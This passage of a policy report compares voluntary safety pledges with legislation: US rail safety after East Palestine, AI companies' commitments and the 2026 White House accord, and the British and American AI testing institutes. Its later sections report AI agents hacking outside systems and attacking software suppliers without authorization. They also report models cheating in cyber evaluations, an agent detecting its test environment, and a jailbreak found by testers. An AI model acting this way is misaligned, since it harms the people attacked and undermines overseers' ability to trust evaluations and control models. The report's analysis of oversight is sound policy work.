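The railroads' pledge and the bill use the same detector spacing, but under the bill railroads would have to file plans with the FRA and could face fines for not following them. The bill's increase in the maximum fine may matter less than it seems, because the average fine for a rail safety violation in 2023 was under $4,200, so the existing maximum rarely limited the amount.

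Crew size is the most contentious provision. When a House committee debated it, the chairman said that three people had been in the cab at East Palestine, so a two-person rule would not have prevented the accident. The Senate committee argued for the rule in its summary on the grounds that the conductor spotted the fire, secured the remaining cars and quickly alerted emergency services. Both points are right, but legislators have to weigh the help an extra crew member gives after a derailment against the cost of having one on every trip.

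An FRA rule of April 2024 already requires two-person crews on most trains. The Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026) shows how unstable such rules can be. The FRA proposed one in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying the data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court later overturned the withdrawal, and the FRA proposed a new rule in 2022, before the accident. Putting the requirement into a statute would stop a future administration from repealing it by regulation.

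### The bill's path since 2023

The Railway Safety Act's original sponsors included the Ohio senators Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, and J.D. Vance, a Republican who is now vice president. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on May 10, 2023, but the full Senate never passed it. The committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026), a press release from Cantwell's side, blames opposition from Republicans and railroad executives.

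Cantwell and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, led a group of eight senators who introduced a new version on February 24, 2026. In May Representative Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, offered it as an amendment to a five-year transport bill. The House transportation committee adopted the amendment despite its chairman's opposition.

In June, Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) reported that the controversial rail amendment, highway funding and fees on electric vehicles were all causing problems for the transport bill. The Senate had not formally considered its own bill. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy urged senators to attach the Railway Safety Act either to the full transport bill or to a temporary extension of existing law. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reported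 that Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of one of the committees involved, said she was leaning against adding it to an extension.

Congress passed an extension to December 11 without the rail measure. The vote was 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reported that the full House had not debated the five-year bill by early November and was unlikely to before January. On December 2 lawmakers were still negotiating over what would follow the extension, according to *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

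If Congress doesn't act before the new members take office in January, the bills will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead its transportation committee, wants to start from the current transport bill. If he uses the version the committee approved, the rail safety provisions will already be in it.

### Whether the promises slowed the bill

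The railroads made their promises when public anger was greatest, which is consistent with trying to head off a law. Opponents of the bill could then argue that the industry was already acting. But the C3RS pledge did not prevent the bill's early progress, since the Senate committee approved it ten weeks after the pledge. The pledge also addressed none of the bill's most disputed provisions, such as crew size.

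The events of 2026 are better evidence that other obstacles were enough to stall the bill. By then journalists and unions had publicized the broken pledge, so it is unlikely to have reassured many legislators. The bill had the administration's support but still got stuck in a larger dispute over transport funding, and a committee chair in each chamber resisted it. Free-market groups also lobbied against it, according to Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*.

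The promises could still have had an effect in 2023. Public attention was much greater then, and even a small loss of support might have deprived the bill of its best chance to pass. Evidence of that would have to come from senators who changed their position because of the promises. Neither Cantwell's account of the 2023 failure nor Bloomberg Government's account of the 2026 delay lists the promises as a cause.

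The broken pledge has since become an argument for legislation. Mark Wallace, BLET's president, said the industry's inaction since the derailment shows that "we can't trust" the major railroads to raise standards without Congress. If railroads continue to stay out of C3RS, Verna wants a law requiring them to take part. Such a law could make them join, but experience at the three trial terminals suggests employees would still need time and visible results before they trusted the program enough to report their mistakes.

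## AI companies' voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023 the leading AI companies have made safety promises to two American presidents and at an international summit, and have published their own safety policies. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed an accord at the White House. It adds external auditors and board committees to the earlier promises but sets no penalty for breaking them. California, New York and the European Union have written some of the same promises into law.

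### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to let outsiders report flaws and to publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in 2024.

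Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. It works on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, shares information among its members and runs a fund for safety research. It is closer to a research association than to INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, because it does not inspect or grade its members.

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

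Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A framework typically names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then describes how the company will test for that capability and which safeguards a model that has it needs before release. The company chooses the threshold at which safeguards are required, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework.

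### How well companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored the public disclosures of the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. The average company got a little over half of the available points, and the best, OpenAI, got 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

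These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it, because details could help a thief. It could, however, safely disclose that an outside firm had tested its security. The low score therefore mainly shows that the public cannot tell which companies kept this promise.

Later assessments have not been much more favorable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades reflect a panel's view of good practice as well as what companies had promised, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a pledge.

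Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Google replied that it was honoring them. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for it, so either position was tenable.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

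The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. In the best-known incident, autonomous OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the government and the main companies responded with a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but officials did not publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

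The September document, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is public and fits on one page. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists those who signed it alongside President Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one.

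The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) gives the four steps in most detail.

1. Internal controls. Companies monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
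2. An internal team. It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the control and monitoring systems are working as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

Companies already use much the same structure for their financial accounts. Auditors who follow this wording will compare a company's controls with the company's own intentions, a limitation that matters more for AI than for accounts. Suppose a company decides to hold back any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and acted on the result, but the accord does not require the auditor to assess whether half is a safe threshold.

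Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

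Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. External audits and independent board committees are the most substantial additions, at least for companies that had neither. The accord could also gain some legal force through the law against misleading investors, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

### The Senate bill blocked the same day

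On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through the Senate without a vote. Any one senator can block a bill brought up this way. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. This account, including the bill's name, comes from Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

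Under the bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

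Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He said he was still working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

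None of these reasons refers to the accord, and the Senate talks were in trouble before anyone signed it. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that senators disagreed about how far to go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from those talks would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. By the morning of September 29, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner had planned to seek a vote five days earlier (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

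The accord may still make a law less likely. The planned White House meeting had been in the news since September 24, so senators knew something was coming. After the meeting, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised the companies' principles but did not commit to legislation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration and the Republican leadership had both resisted regulation before the accord existed.

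The day after the signing, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of AI models that cause harm (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to require testing before models are released.

The companies' own position was mixed too. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that technology executives were asking for rules while Trump and Congress were in no hurry. In June, OpenAI had proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, a plan that Khan examines in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that already follows California's rules would lose little from a federal version of them, and might gain a lot if the federal law later replaced stricter state laws. The economic models predict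 that companies will support a bill in this situation.

### The task force and its deadlines

Trump said at the signing that someone he would name and a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Congress created Clayton's post on the 9/11 Commission's advice, but the force has no comparable statute, so a later president could disband it.

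The force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates for the first time. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

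The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, because by February anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and will write those standards themselves.

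The accord barely specifies who may conduct audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards this gap as a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements. But accreditation did help make offshore safety audits more consistent.

### What an outside reviewer could establish

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low.

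METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of the company's safeguards or training. That conclusion therefore needs checking again with each stronger model. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

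In its review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could therefore test Anthropic's argument and find weaknesses in it, but could not establish that the models were safe. Better auditors would not fully solve this, because nobody yet has a reliable test for misalignment. Even if an auditor hired under the accord reported that every control was working as intended, METR's doubts about whether those controls are good enough would remain.

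### The case for voluntary measures

Speed is the best argument for pledges. The six companies agreed to the accord and a set of deadlines within about two months, while senators from the two parties had not managed to introduce a joint bill before the election. A willing company can act even faster. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without being ordered to.

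Companies also know more than legislators about how their models work and fail. Trump used this to defend self-policing, saying the models' complexity makes them very hard for an outsider to examine. That is a reason for outsiders to work closely with the companies' engineers, but a weak reason to leave the checking to the companies. The nuclear regulator also needed the utilities' technical knowledge, and still had its own inspectors at every plant.

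Pledges are easy to revise, which matters in a field where a test can become useless within a year. An AI rule that named particular tests might become outdated even faster than the 1997 rules on oil spill plans. A law can partly avoid this problem by requiring each company to keep a current safety framework and follow it, as California's does.

### The case against

Competition gives every company a reason to do less than it promised. Suppose a company loses nothing by testing for an extra month if its rival also waits, but falls behind if the rival releases first. Each company will wait only if it trusts the other to wait. The accord doesn't create that trust, because auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, and rivals never see the reports.

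OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competition as a reason to loosen their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

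Both changes were public, although critics describe such changes as quiet weakening, and Anthropic's new policy also introduced the kind of risk report that METR reviewed. But both companies removed or qualified a promise when it might have become difficult to keep. Pledges are written for that situation, and they are least dependable then if companies can revise them at will.

Companies also face financial pressure. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Reports about the Hugging Face hack lend his doubts some support. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the hack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. If that account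 is right, people inside the company saw the danger and the decision-makers overruled or ignored them. An external auditor who reported only to the same executives might do no better, which is a good argument for the accord's independent board committees.

Letting the company choose its auditor is a further weakness, because an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid a damaging report. Outside auditors may also achieve little if they check only procedures, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

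### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply.

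| Subject | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The same | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks; the code asks for a written framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Protecting model weights | The framework must explain how | The same | Adequate security required |
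| External audit | Not required | Not required | Not required by the act; the code asks for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American states require companies to publish their frameworks and report incidents, which the accord does not. The accord calls for an external auditor and an independent board committee. Neither state requires these, so the companies will do more than state law requires if they carry out all four steps.

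Before California's act, a company that ignored its own framework risked only some bad publicity. Now a large developer that breaks its published framework may also be breaking state law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation. The state's attorney general can now take such a case to court, which nobody could have done over the Seoul commitments.

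The law still lets a company write an undemanding framework or revise it, as long as it publishes the new version. A fine of $1 million is trivial for companies spending heavily on data centers. Europe's fines are large enough to matter, but the Commission has had little time to use its powers. The state laws may not last, since Cruz and the Trump administration want federal law to override them.

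### An AI inspectorate on the nuclear model

Some proposals for AI would go beyond company-chosen auditors and create a shared inspectorate like INPO. Its teams would inspect every leading developer, compare them and tell all the chief executives the results. This would address the competition problem, since each company would learn whether its rivals were cutting corners. Trump said the accord's signers were "going to be policing each other", but the accord gives no company the right to inspect another.

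AI companies come closest to meeting the first of Rees's conditions for effective self-regulation, a shared fate. The Hugging Face breach led to demands for rules on all developers, not only OpenAI. But AI companies depend on one another less than nuclear utilities did, because an AI company might gain many of a disgraced rival's users within days, while a utility could not take a damaged plant's customers.

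The second condition is a small group of companies that don't compete closely. Six signers are a small group, but they compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. INPO borrows most of its inspectors from its members, but an AI company would probably not let a rival's engineer study its unreleased models. An AI body would therefore need permanent inspectors of its own, or would have to limit borrowed staff to subjects such as physical security. Antitrust law could also make it harder for the companies to agree to delay a release or to punish a member.

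The lack of a strong regulator is a more serious obstacle. INPO's warnings changed little at Peach Bottom until the federal regulator had closed the plant. No American agency has clear authority to stop a developer from releasing an unsafe model. Warner's board or the Senate's draft bill might have supplied some of it. Until a law grants that authority, an AI inspectorate could report a bad result to the White House task force, which could only apply political pressure.

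The inspectors would also need to know what to measure. Those at nuclear plants could easily count unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses, though these were imperfect measures. METR's review suggests that AI has no equally dependable indicator of the danger that worries people most. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, has suggested certification similar to that for international quality management standards. That would be easier to set up, but it would check management systems, as Responsible Care did.

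A narrower inspectorate looks more practical. It could test whether outsiders can steal a company's model weights, whether models under test can reach the open internet and whether staff report incidents promptly. Experts can already check these things, and companies could share the results without revealing how they train their models. The Frontier Model Forum already provides a way to share information, but the companies would have to give it inspectors and let them in.

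## Government AI institutes without regulatory powers

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, fix a problem or delay a release. Both have since changed their names. The British institute has kept publishing its findings, while the American one has published less about American models and developed closer ties to the White House.

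### Set up without legislation

The British government turned a task force into the AI Safety Institute and announced it at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute at the same summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the US institute began with a budget of $10 million and signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

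No legislature voted on either body, so a later government could close or reshape it by order, as happened to the American offshore drilling bureaus. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open.

Each institute can ask for early access to a model, tell the company what it finds, advise the government and publish its results. The company decides whether to take part and what to do about the findings.

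### What changed with the names

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI) on February 14, 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In its review of the year, AISI described this as a "clearer, more focused remit".

AISI's research has changed less than its renaming implies. In May 2024 it was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Since the renaming, it has added work on fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, but it has also studied flattery by chatbots, political persuasion and whether models would sabotage safety research.

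The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation when he announced the change, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. FedScoop judged that its main role was mostly unchanged. Axios had reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that a draft announcement kept largely the same responsibilities.

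The American body was renamed a second time after an executive order of September 29, 2026, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under its mission statement, the center is still meant to make voluntary agreements and test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It is also meant to assess foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

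| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million in 2026 | $10 million at the start and in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | Several departures, and no permanent director in November 2026 |
| Model tests published before the 2025 renaming | American models, some tested jointly with the US institute | American models, tested jointly with the British institute |
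| Model tests published since | American and Chinese models | Mainly Chinese models |

The institutes' names matter less than the differences in what they publish. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the American center has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. That is too sweeping, because NIST has since issued guidance on incidents during training and testing, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But the public can't learn from these documents how safe the leading American models are.

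The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

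Critics fear that the White House will suppress or soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. The British institute, which is also close to its government, wrote to the prime minister on November 29, and his office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Working near the head of government therefore doesn't require secrecy, but an institute without a statute has little protection if its government prefers secrecy.

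### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on testing AI models, less than two weeks after postponing an earlier version, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process with three main steps.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
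2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold.
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order expressly forbids using this process to require a license or approval for new models. It also covers much less than the center's own agreements, which extend to biological and chemical weapons.

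Axios noted that the order gave the Commerce Department's testing center no role, although NIST's director is among the officials consulted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new process to build on the center's existing tests, and Reuters reported in October that the center did have a role in the framework.

On August 3, US officials finished a voluntary AI testing framework, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government withheld the document and did not say what measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

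Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, argues that the order, though voluntary, builds significant institutions. That is plausible, since a later law could require companies to use a testing process that already exists. But a classified test run by an intelligence agency is harder for outsiders to judge than the reports the American institute published in 2024. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. The government could still disclose which models it had tested and whether it had asked for changes.

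### What testing has found

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, and published the results for each model after it came out. The tests showed that companies would let governments test unreleased models, but not that the testing affected a release.

Better evidence came in September 2025, when both companies described what government testers had found. OpenAI reported that the American center had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had already released the agent, though it had given the center early access to learn how the system worked.

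Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response. In both cases government experts found problems that the companies had missed, and the companies acted. But these accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicize findings they ignored. A flaw that takes a day to fix is also an easier test of a company's willingness to act than a finding that would delay a major release by months.

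Testing has also given governments a better idea of how quickly the danger is growing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the British AI minister (Narayan, 2026) reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were ahead of that trend. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than the company's earlier models did.

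The American center now does some of its work through private partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions written with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. Scale tested about 30 models on them. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models to pass.

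The tests also have weaknesses. In July 2026 AISI found that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber skills. Earlier that year, an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out which organization was running it. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere than it seems.

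Testing can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine AISI cyber evaluation. AISI disclosed the incident, later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a software supplier, and tightened its security. An institute with the power to demand the most dangerous models would need to contain them at least as well as their developers do.

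### Whether voluntary access is enough

The argument for voluntary testing is that inspectors learn more from companies that want to help them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced agreements with both institutes in May 2026, argues that good testing needs sustained collaboration between companies and governments. Companies can explain how their safeguards work, supply versions of their models with some safeguards removed, and fix problems during testing. If a regulator compelled them, they might do only the legal minimum and tell their engineers to speak through lawyers.

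Cooperation is fairly widespread. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to the American center. AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

But a company can withdraw or limit this access when testing matters most. It has more reason than usual to refuse outside testing, or to allow three days when the testers need thirty, if it plans to release a model in ten days, a rival has just released a better one, and its own staff have seen worrying results. The models that governments test may therefore be safer than the ones they don't.

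The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This overlooks the tests done by government institutes, though those also take place only if the companies agree to them.

Compulsory access need not end cooperation. American nuclear utilities share their problems with the industry's own inspectors even though a federal regulator can close their plants. The largest AI developers also seem to think testing can be useful when it is compulsory. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluation of models by the American center before release. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan the center could not block a model, and a company could release it if the center missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system,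 modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Khan concludes that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to test every new model in time. On $10 million a year, a center with the legal right to test every model might still have to let some through untested. The British institute's output suggests that a larger budget would probably improve testing even without new powers.

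### Bills to put the institutes into law

Neither institute has a founding statute. In July 2024 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have given the American institute a legal basis, but that Congress ended without passing it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes it as a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Senator Warner's bill, which a single objection blocked in September, would have created a separate safety board in the Commerce Department with powers the American institute lacks.

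Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. After the incidents of summer 2026, the government announced new measures on October 12 in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they included planned "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Until Parliament passes stronger legislation, AISI depends on companies' consent.

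### A commission that used the defense bill

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had no regulatory powers either, but some of its advice became law. Congress created it in the 2018 defense act, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published its final report in March 2021, but it had already sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, in time for legislators to include some of them in that year's defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a proposal attached to it doesn't have to pass as a separate bill.

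As with the 9/11 Commission, how many of the AI commission's recommendations became law depends on what counts as adoption. For example, the AI commission wanted the Pentagon's AI center to report to the secretary of defense, but the defense act that became law on January 1, 2021 had it report to the deputy secretary. That could count as a full or partial success.

The commission's role is also easy to overstate. The same defense act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research on AI. That law, now codified at *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, took effect two months before the commission's final report, and the leaders of the House science committee had introduced their own version in March 2020.

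Most of the commission's proposals were for government agencies, and covered matters such as how the Pentagon should organize its AI work and whom it should hire. A bill to let the American center demand models would put a new duty on some of the country's most valuable companies, so it would face opposition that the commission's proposals did not. A proposal to give the center a statutory mission and a larger budget, but no power over companies, would fit much more easily into a defense bill.
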